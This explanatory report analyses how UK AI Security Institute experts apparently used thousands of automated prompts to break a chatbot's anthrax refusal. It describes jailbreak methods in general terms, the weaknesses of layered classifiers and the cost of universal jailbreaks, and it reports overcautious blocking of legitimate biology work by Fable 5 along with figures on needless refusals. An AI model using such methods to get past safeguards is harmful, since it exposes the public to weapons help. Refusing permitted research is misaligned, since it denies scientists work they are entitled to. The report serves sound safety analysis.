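# How automated prompts broke a chatbot's anthrax refusal at the UK AI Security Institute

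## What was reported in May 2026

On 24 May 2026 The New York Times reported that four experts at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, had got an AI chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but answered after the experts used a computer program to send it thousands of prompts. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), by Adam Satariano and a co-author, is the only source of public information about the episode. Newspapers in other countries reprinted the article.

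Anthrax is a bacterial disease that several states worked on as a weapon in the twentieth century. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, killing five people. Companies that build chatbots therefore try to keep them from explaining how to produce anthrax.

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Companies then train these models further to act as assistants. The message a user sends is called a prompt. Replies usually involve some randomness, so the same prompt sent twice can produce different answers.

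A safeguard is any measure a company uses to stop its system from helping with harmful requests. The safeguard users notice most is the refusal, a reply in which the system declines to help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

### The institute and its red team

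OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces the institute to a government taskforce that had been at work since April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the new body that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it. The minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit", which had never centred on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. When the article came out, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Two months later the government announced that it would divide that department's work among others and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

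The reporters put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper's number probably leaves some people out. It also gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. The reporters don't say what period the £360 million covers, but at that rate it would last about five and a half years. By either measure, the institute is large for its kind. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026.

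The institute has no regulatory power. It studies what AI systems can do in areas such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of people, and it tests leading systems before and after their release. In April 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave the institute access for safety testing to Mythos, a model it was keeping from the public. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive this access.

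Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, leads the red team, which tries to get past the safeguards and usually succeeds. Five months before the anthrax story, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) described the institute's findings that safeguards were getting better, that protection varied between companies, and that testers could still bypass every system they had tried. The May story was therefore news mainly because the answer was about anthrax and because repeated automated prompts had overcome the chatbot's refusal.

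### The demonstration

A long article about the institute opens with three short paragraphs on the episode. The reporters set it in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square in London and date it only to "a recent Tuesday". Four people whom the reporters describe as experts in artificial intelligence were trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The experts asked it in various ways for a list of the ingredients, and it replied, "I'm sorry I can't help with that."

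The experts then used what the reporters call a custom algorithm, meaning a step-by-step computer procedure made or adapted for the purpose, to send the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts. Specialists call this kind of testing automated red-teaming when software writes, sends or scores the test prompts. The word "automated" doesn't specify which of those jobs the institute's software did, and a program that only sends a prepared list is much simpler than one that writes new prompts based on earlier replies.

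The reporters write that the chatbot eventually "caved" and gave a detailed list of materials and equipment, along with step-by-step directions for production at home. The experts had at first asked only for a list of ingredients. The reporters don't say whether later prompts asked for more or the chatbot added the rest without being asked.

In a bracketed sentence that follows, the newspaper said it had agreed to withhold the system's name "for safety reasons". "Agreed" implies that someone asked, presumably the institute, though the reporters do not identify who. Naming the system would show hostile users which chatbot to try. But without the name, outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same system, and the company that makes it has no reason to respond publicly.

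It is not entirely clear how much of this the reporters saw for themselves. They describe the demonstration in their own voice, which by newspaper custom suggests that they watched it or had satisfied themselves that it happened as told. They are more careful to attribute other claims to the organisation, which "said" it had got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The natural inference is that the reporters watched the anthrax demonstration, but they never quite say so, and an onlooker could not have checked every detail. A visitor could see a refusal appear on a screen, and later a long reply with a list and a series of steps, but would have to take somebody's word that the prompts ran into the thousands or that the algorithm was custom-made.

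In the article, Davies spoke about the team's work in general. He told the reporters, "We try really hard to get the answers out," and described how companies try to fix what the team finds. The reporters include no comment from him on the anthrax test and do not say he was one of the four.

### What the reporters left out

Several facts that a reader would need in order to weigh the demonstration are missing from the article:

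- The exact date. A photograph of the institute's chief technology officer, taken at its London offices, carries the date 12 May 2026. That was a Tuesday, but nothing in the article ties the picture to the test.
- Which chatbot it was, and which version. Companies change their models and safeguards often, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.
- The kind of access the experts had. They may have used the same product as any customer, or they may have had an arrangement with the company. The institute works with released and unreleased systems alike. It also claims "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, whereas the reporters write that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.
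- The time the whole thing took. "Eventually" could cover twenty minutes or a working day, or longer if the software had started before the visitors came.
- The number of failures. Thousands of prompts went in and the article describes one answer. Were there others? Did the successful prompt work again when the experts sent it a second time?
- The algorithm: how it chose its prompts, whether it learned from the replies, how much computing it needed, and whether the institute had built it from published work or from its own.
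- Whether anyone qualified checked the answer. The four were experts in artificial intelligence. The institute also employs weapons inspectors and public health researchers, so it probably had colleagues at hand who could judge the text, or at least knew whom to ask. The reporters mention no such check.

Some of these omissions are prudent. Publishing the algorithm would give it to the people the institute worries about, and the case for withholding the chatbot's name is nearly as strong. It is harder to see the harm in reporting how long the anthrax test took, especially as the same article gives a time of about six hours for the red team's separate test of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Saying whether a biologist had read the answer would have done no harm either, and it would have been more informative than any other single fact on the list. The most likely explanation is that the reporters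 were writing a profile of the institute and used the anthrax test as its opening scene.

The missing check matters because the reporters call the answer a "recipe" and the product a "lethal mixture" that one could make at home. The anthrax bacterium is a living organism, which nobody makes by mixing ingredients, so "mixture" is an odd term for it and unlikely to be a specialist's. "Recipe" describes only the form of the text, a list followed by steps, and the steps could still be wrong. Language models can produce fluent, well-ordered instructions that contain serious errors, and a reader without training in the subject will usually miss them. "Lethal" and "at home" are stronger claims, about what would happen if someone followed the text, and the article has no support for them except the text itself.

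The article does support the claim that the chatbot complied, meaning that it answered a forbidden request, whether or not the answer was correct. That is a failure of the safeguard, because a company that wants its chatbot to refuse such questions wants it to refuse every time and doesn't want to rely on the answers being wrong.

Nobody involved appears to have said anything more in public since. Two syndicated versions of the article describe the demonstration in the same words, and neither carries a correction. The institute does not seem to have published an account of the test, which would fit with The New York Times's report that it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. No company has said that the chatbot was its own or disputed the result. Official news about the institute has since been about other matters. In September,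 for example, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that the chief technology officer in that photograph would step back from her post and become vice-chair.

### The argument that readers will draw

The anthrax demonstration is easy to confuse with a different New York Times report, in which biosecurity experts tested publicly accessible chatbots and got strikingly detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens. Alexe (2026) starts from that other report in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* and voices acute concern that chatbots may lower long-standing barriers to biological and toxin attacks. In the institute's case, it is uncertain whether the public could use the system and whether the people reading the answers knew the subject. Many people who read the anthrax story will conclude that chatbots of this kind endanger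 the public, but those who confuse the two stories will be relying on evidence from the other report.

Taken by itself, the demonstration leads to the conclusion only with the help of some further assumptions. Spelled out, the argument runs like this. An official red team got a chatbot to answer a question about making anthrax. Moreover:

1. The safeguards that failed are the ones the public meets.
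2. The failure is repeatable: someone who tried again would get such an answer again.
3. An outsider could bring it about without the company noticing.
4. The answer would help someone make a weapon.
5. The weakness stays open after its discovery.

Therefore chatbots of this kind endanger the public.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If the first four are true but the company repaired the fault the following week, the danger has passed. If only the fourth is false, anybody can get the answer at any time, but the answer is worthless. The company then has an embarrassing product, and the public is no worse off than before. A reader can find each premise quite plausible and still have little reason to accept all five. If each premise were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about one in three. This figure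 only illustrates how quickly doubts add up, because the premises are not in fact independent. For instance, if the experts used the ordinary public product, the first and third premises both become more likely.

The conclusion might still be true on other grounds, such as the tests that Alexe discusses, even if the anthrax demonstration did nothing to establish it. The degree of danger also varies. An answer could help only a little, or help only someone who already had laboratory training, and an outsider might go unnoticed on one service but lose the account within an hour on another.

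The article covers the five points unevenly. For the first, the reporters disclose neither the version nor the kind of access. The second depends on what the thousands of prompts achieved. They may have led to a wording that works whenever anyone sends it, so anyone who learned it could skip the search. Or they may have produced one lucky reply that would not recur in another thousand attempts. The newspaper's few sentences are consistent with both. The reporters describe success on one subject and do not claim the stronger result of a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests to the same system.

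As for the third premise, the testers were a government body with permission to attack. A stranger who sent thousands of prompts about anthrax from a private account would be in a different position, though how different depends on what the company watches for. The word "recipe" makes the fourth premise more persuasive because it suggests instructions that someone could follow. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with other available sources. Even a correct answer might give very little uplift if it repeated what a library holds or left out the parts that are hard to do in practice.

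Of the five premises, the article comes closest to giving evidence on the fifth, and that evidence counts against it. Davies told the reporters that his team shares its results with the companies, which then try to fix the problem. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the release. That was a different test, and the fixes came before the public had the product, so the anthrax weakness may not have been fixed. But a reader should not assume that it was left open. Someone who wants to keep the argument could loosen the fifth premise to say that some weakness always remains. The institute's record of getting past every system it had tested supports this. But the argument would then depend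 mostly on that record, and the other four premises would have to hold for the remaining weakness, about which the anthrax demonstration offers no direct evidence.

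## What a refusal is, and what other safeguards surround a chatbot

The argument's first premise is that the safeguards that failed in the anthrax demonstration are the ones the public encounters. The reporters mention only one sign of a safeguard, the message "I'm sorry I can't help with that." But large AI companies now use several safeguards at once on their chatbots, and more than one of them could have produced that message.

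### Refusals, blocks and bans

Strictly speaking, only a reply that the chatbot's own language model writes counts as a refusal. The model produces it word by word, as it would produce a poem or a cake recipe. It need not be curt. In response to a question about a dangerous microbe, a model may give some general facts and leave out anything a person could act on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) counts such a reply as a success, along with an outright refusal. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and safeguards, usually on the day of release.)

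Refusing is different from not knowing. A model that lacks the information may say so or give a false answer. A model may refuse whether or not it has the information, and the wording of the refusal doesn't show which. So the chatbot's first refusals in the anthrax test are not evidence that it had a correct recipe.

A block comes from a classifier, a model separate from the main one that checks prompts or replies and stops any that contain something forbidden. The main model may already have written a full answer by then. The user sees a stock message, a reply that breaks off or, on some services, a reply from a weaker model. A ban applies to the user rather than the message. It is the most severe form of account-level enforcement, in which the company watches an account over time and can restrict or close it.

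OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its general products rely on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to hinder people who seek biological or chemical weapons. An attacker may be able to get past a refusal just by rewording the request. To avoid a block, the attacker must also get the exchange past a second model, and after a ban the attacker needs another account.

### How a company trains a model to refuse

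After its first stage of training, a language model has no habit of refusing requests. Given the first half of a recipe, it continues with the second half. To teach it to refuse, the company writes a policy on what the system should not provide and collects some prompts that the policy allows and others that it prohibits. The model replies to these prompts, and people or other models score the replies against the policy. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. After enough rounds, the model usually refuses questions about making a weapon.

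OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took its biology examples for the model partly from real conversations and partly from artificial ones, some built around imagined threats. It also added adversarial training, in which the model is trained on prompts meant to jailbreak it.

Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule. A fixed rule, such as a line of code that blocked every message containing the word "anthrax", would work the same way every time. But it would also block a farmer asking about a sick cow and a student asking about the 2001 anthrax letters, and it would miss anyone who described the disease without naming it. A trained tendency handles such cases much better, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal. The model learned from examples, so it may not refuse a prompt unlike any of them. The same training also rewards helpful answers, so when a harmful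 request resembles a harmless one, the model has learned tendencies both to refuse and to answer. And because replies involve some randomness, a prompt that the model nearly always refuses can still occasionally get an answer.

OpenAI's scores for three successive models roughly indicate how strong the tendency is. The scores are for the models alone, without classifiers, on difficult biology prompts, including some from red-teaming. "Dual-use" requests could serve either good or harmful ends.

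| Score out of 1 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests: safe reply | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests: safe reply | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless requests: no needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.5 fell short on about 4% of the severe requests, and Astra on about 0.2%. These are not failure rates for everyday use, because ordinary users send easier prompts. But someone who sends thousands of prompts in search of a failure could still find one, even at Astra's rate.

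The tendency can also weaken from one version to the next, apparently without anyone intending it. This autumn the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's latest flagship model before its November release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One early variant ran with its biology classifiers switched off, leaving only its trained refusals. It rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening, though earlier models had done better under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. The variants with all their production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so an ordinary customer would probably never have noticed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing them.

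### One request through a layered system

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, a month before the anthrax story, describes how such a system handles requests about cyberattacks. The unnamed chatbot could belong to any company and may work differently, but the description makes the sequence easy to follow.

When a user asks for help with an attack, the model may refuse, leaving nothing harmful to stop. But suppose the user has found a wording that gets an answer. The first classifier, which is small and fast, checks only whether the exchange is about cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. Most conversations are about something else and aren't checked further, so the company doesn't have to run a compute-heavy check on every message.

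If the topic matches, a second, slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the reply with a written list of threats. It identifies which entry, if any, the reply falls under and blocks the reply if that entry counts as high-risk. The user then doesn't get the answer, even though the main model has produced it. OpenAI may also refer the account for closer review.

Checking the reply has an advantage over checking the question, because an attacker can disguise a question as almost anything, but the attack fails unless the reply contains something usable. The second model also only has to compare text with a policy, without the competing task of helping the user.

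A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different prompts from the first. Suppose each layer misses one harmful request in twenty. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in four hundred, but if they make the same mistakes, the pair still misses one in twenty. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, according to the Astra card. A determined attacker searches for prompts on which both layers fail, so the one-in-four-hundred figure is too optimistic for such attacks.

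By September OpenAI was describing the same two-tier monitor for biology and chemistry as well as for cyberattacks. It had also added a check that tracks patterns in the model's internal calculations as it writes. If these patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen until another check clears or stops it. OpenAI uses this only for its higher-risk cases.

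### The biological test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's April card also describes a test in which expert red-teamers tried to get past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards before its release. They used prompts about biological misuse and written criteria for what counted as serious assistance. With sustained effort, they got past the model itself, but OpenAI writes that its safety reasoning classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The company adds that, in the configuration that went on sale, the safeguards together blocked all the serious jailbreaks the testers had found and verified.

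If that is right, someone watching the model alone would have seen roughly what the newspaper described, a chatbot that refuses at first and gives in after much effort. Someone using the finished product would have seen the answer blocked, so the model's failure to refuse does not necessarily mean that the whole system failed.

The test is weaker evidence that the whole system was strong. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks the experts found, how many the classifier caught at the first attempt, or how long anyone tried. The final result covers jailbreaks that the company already knew about, and it had used the findings to check the system's coverage before launch, so a new jailbreak might have done better. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It defeated the layers together, drawing forbidden content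 in response to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. Finding it took six hours of expert work, so this is presumably the six-hour test in the newspaper article.

The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a quicker version that OpenAI released on 5 May, reports that the model alone did worse than its predecessor on some of the artificial prompts about biology. When OpenAI reran the prompts with its automated monitors on, the model and monitors together did significantly better. For some prompts, only the monitors worked. OpenAI treats them as part of what makes the product acceptable.

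### What strictness costs

A company could make dangerous answers much rarer by refusing everything that sounds like biology. Anthropic came close to this when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, about two weeks after the anthrax story. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

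Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, was one of the people whose requests the classifier flagged. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable on its release day to help translate the existing code of a program called salmon into another programming language. Salmon measures gene activity from sequencing data. Patro had sent detailed instructions for building and testing the new version, but the system immediately flagged the request as a safety concern and offered to send it to an older model. Patro doesn't know exactly what triggered the classifier, though it was probably the genetics vocabulary. The rewrite was eventually completed, but some of Patro's preparation was wasted, and Patro concluded that the model was no use for computer science research.

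This is one annoyed user's account, but Anthropic's figures suggest such cases were common. In August the company retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, and fallbacks on biology fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. People who ask about lab results or symptoms, or who study biology, should now see far fewer fallbacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful material and on dual-use research. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the company gives no figure for how many harmful requests the narrower classifier lets through.

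Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic accepts that this makes it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Honest and hostile requests can be identical, and when they are, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, which began with scientists isolating the toxic components of a snake venom.

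OpenAI's results show the same trade-off. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell from about eight in a hundred harmless prompts to one, while replies to severe requests became slightly less safe. Astra refused more harmless prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its replies to severe requests were safer. In SecureBio's test of Astra with safeguards running, which OpenAI reports in its card, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. About one in six of the requests it should have refused still received a real answer, though not necessarily a dangerous one. SecureBio had noted that such replies from the previous model varied a good deal in risk.

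Even a classifier with a low error rate will mostly stop innocent people, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is innocent. Suppose that one question in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and that a classifier wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It will then stop about a thousand harmless questions for every malicious one it screens. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the malicious question could lead to, and Anthropic considers that harm potentially catastrophic in biology. That seems a defensible reason for a broad classifier, but a company will always be under pressure to narrow it because it stops so many harmless questions.

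Both companies now try to avoid this trade-off by restricting some users less than others. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is the same model as Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but the public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that version 5.2 keeps this arrangement and that life scientists can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Biology and chemistry researchers without this access must use the less capable Opus models, even under the scheme for academic laboratories described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's similar programme for vetted biology organisations loosens some restrictions on dual-use work but still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous help.

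### Which safeguards failed in the anthrax test

Because of these arrangements, the same model can have different safeguards depending on who is using it, and testers often get versions that ordinary customers never see. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra in its production form, without classifiers, and with no biological safeguards of either kind. The AI Security Institute received two versions of GPT-5.5 for its cyber tests, one representative of the launch version and one that OpenAI had altered to refuse less. There is nothing improper in this, since testers can't fully measure what a model can do if it refuses their requests.

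The reporters don't say which kind of system the four experts used. If it was the ordinary product of a company that uses classifiers, the prompts defeated both the trained refusals and the classifiers, and the first premise is true. If it was the same model with the classifiers switched off, the prompts defeated only the trained refusals, and the classifiers might have blocked the same prompts from a member of the public. Or the chatbot may never have had classifiers, as with an open-weight model running on the institute's own computers. The premise would be true of that chatbot, but we could infer little from the result about more heavily guarded ones.

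"I'm sorry I can't help with that" fits all three. Models learn to write sentences like this, and a company might also display one when a classifier blocks an exchange. So it's unclear which safeguard stopped the first questions, let alone which ones the later prompts had to get past. The message does make it unlikely that the experts were using a version without any safeguards.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. Classifiers that check replies are designed to catch a long reply with a list of materials and a series of steps, so it is a little easier to explain how this one reached the screen if no such classifier was running. But people testing safeguards have good reason to leave them switched on, and the institute's success against the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 shows that it can defeat several layers at once. On balance, the first premise is plausible, but the article doesn't establish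 it. The institute could settle the matter, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker, by saying whether the classifiers that ordinary customers face were running during the test.

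## What counts as breaking a safeguard, and how its strength is measured

The argument's second premise is that someone who tried again would get such an answer again. Even if the four experts faced the same safeguards as ordinary customers, whether that premise holds would depend on what kind of success they had.

### Four grades of success

From weakest to strongest, a red team can achieve:

1. A single forbidden answer. The system complied once.
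2. A repeatable answer. The prompt that worked keeps working when someone sends it again.
3. A universal jailbreak. One method works across many harmful requests to the same system.
4. A universal jailbreak at full accuracy. The answers are as accurate as those of an equally capable model that has no safeguards.

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so a single answer can be luck. If a chatbot refuses a certain question 999 times in 1,000, someone who asks it 5,000 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, but the prompt that succeeded is no better than the others and will almost certainly fail next time. Someone else might try 5,000 different wordings, the last of which works nine times out of ten. In both cases an onlooker would see a long run of refusals and then an answer. Sending the successful prompt another ten times would show which case it was,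 and would take a few minutes.

Even a repeatable answer covers only one question, and someone trying to make a weapon would have many. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, therefore distinguished one-off answers from universal jailbreaks in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave five months before the anthrax story. By his definition, a universal jailbreak lets people carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, and "consistently get out harmful, accurate information".

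Accuracy needs its own grade because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found that jailbreaks could make a model up to 91 per cent less useful, and that more capable models did no better. The strongest models now lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost only 7.7 per cent. The most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, which are very different from laboratory instructions, but the researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

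The AI Security Institute (AISI) places its own results in the top grade. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute gives no figures for this. The standard also compares answers only with those of the unprotected model, so if that model gets the biology wrong, a perfect jailbreak will produce the same wrong answer.

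The New York Times's account of the anthrax demonstration shows only that the chatbot gave one forbidden answer. The experts may well have achieved more, since their team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested and probably doesn't stop at one reply. The reporters may not have asked about this. But the article doesn't report a stronger result, so anyone who assumes one is relying on the institute's record.

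### Hours of expert work

The institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, because if every system breaks, recording only whether a system broke can't distinguish a good safeguard from a poor one. The best-known comparison in the Trends Report is between two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

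Davies's talk adds two comparisons and shows how much the time needed to break a safeguard depends on what the testers ask for and which company made the model.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems, released six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, other harms against biology | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
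| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

A model can be hard to break on anthrax and easy to break on most other subjects. Davies says this is because companies deliberately invested in blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests. The difference helps explain why company documents and social media give such different impressions of the same product.

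The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the fortyfold figure as an improvement "between model generations", which suggests an older and a newer model from one company. The institute names neither system and doesn't say that one company made both. If two companies did, part of the difference may be between the companies, and Davies's figures show that this alone can amount to a factor of ten. The work also differed, because the tester of the earlier system found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the testers of the later one had to develop a new jailbreak. The 10 minutes for the earlier system therefore include hardly any research, since somebody else had already done it.

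Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". The attackers improve too, so a safeguard that took seven hours in 2025 might take the same team less time now, with no change to the safeguard. The measure also leaves out several things that matter to the public:

- Novices' time. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, which is surely right for someone starting from nothing, but it gives no measurement. Once a jailbreak is public, a novice may need only to copy it.
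- The chance of being caught. OpenAI writes that it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and switched off certain mitigations and enforcement during testing. Nobody has said whether the timed tests ran under such conditions. But a tester with permission doesn't lose an afternoon's work to a ban, and a stranger might.
- The value of the answers. In its summary of the findings, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

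### Why more capable models are not much safer

The institute tested whether models resist attacks better as they become more capable. Davies recalls that people expected this when he entered the field, since a cleverer model should be better at recognising a trick. The institute used data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well the model resisted the attacks.

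The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. More capable models tended to resist a little better, but the differences were far smaller than the fortyfold difference in expert time. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. It adds that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve too.

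The low R² means that we can't infer much about the unnamed chatbot's safeguards from how advanced it was. It may have been among the best models available in May 2026 and still have been easy to break. But a low R² doesn't prove that capability never helps, and Davies concedes that a single science test is a crude measure of capability.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 its announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) launched a public ranking that applied this measure to four leading models. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks.

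*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the ranking, describes the test, which used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. The researchers prepared 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from building blocks that were mostly public already. Software made 1,000 of them by combining blocks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers first tried each candidate on a small sample of requests, then tried only the promising ones on the full set.

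| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Two of the four models broke for under $300 each, and the other two did not break. For anthrax, the results by domain matter more than these totals. None of the four models yielded a universal jailbreak in biology, and the low prices come entirely from the other domains. FAR.AI's announcement obscures this by saying the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain tested. The technical report lists no universal biology jailbreak for that model, although the expert had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as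 the older version or worse. This is the pattern Davies describes, in which companies protect biology first.

The biology safeguards may be slightly weaker than the results suggest, because the automated graders that decided which replies counted as successes may have missed some universal jailbreaks. Human red-teamers checked a sample and found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 successful biology answers. If the graders missed a third of a jailbreak's successes, it could work on every biology request and still score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. They can't have missed that many for every jailbreak, since ten reached the threshold on Grok 4.3.

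The dollar amounts also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 figure is the money spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would expect to pay for a first success, accounting for the many jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. That estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again leaving out biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay several times more. The order of the models stays the same under every assumption the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

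FAR.AI had no successful jailbreaks to average, so it based the $14,000 figure on how rare one would have to be for a search of that size to miss it. If it had tried twice as many candidates and still found none, the figure would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards.

All these prices cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They don't include the skill needed to build the toolkit or accounts lost to bans, so a novice without it can't get a jailbreak for $58. No one checked that the answers were correct, either. The graders compared replies with lists of points taken from another AI model's answers, so a reply could score well by repeating that model's mistakes.

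### How a system can hold in one test and break in another

FAR.AI reports that two models withstood its attacks, while the institute says it has broken every system it has tested. Both organisations tested GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, but before the model's release the institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI may have strengthened the model between the two tests, but the results would be compatible even if it hadn't, because the two organisations were doing different things.

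FAR.AI wanted to compare several models fairly and cheaply, so it gave each the same prepared attacks. It left out methods that adapt to a particular system's replies because they would have cost too much across so many tests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended systems. The institute's red team, by contrast, tries to break one system, can spend hours adjusting its attack, and sometimes has inside knowledge from the company. A system that withstands FAR.AI's attacks may therefore still fail against the red team's. FAR.AI acknowledges this in its announcement, which calls its result "not a certificate of safety".

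When a safeguard is tested also matters. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the jailbreak had been addressed by the time the model returned on 1 July. FAR.AI tested Fable two weeks later, and its safeguards withstood the tests. A buyer who knew only about FAR.AI's tests would have too high an opinion of the model.

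"Held" also refers only to universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard would not count a jailbreak that worked on half the requests in a domain, or a single answer about anthrax. Before trying any jailbreaks, FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times in plain form. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held, answered one of the cyber requests, which it was supposed to refuse. FAR.AI can still rank it among the most secure systems because one forbidden answer is not a universal jailbreak.

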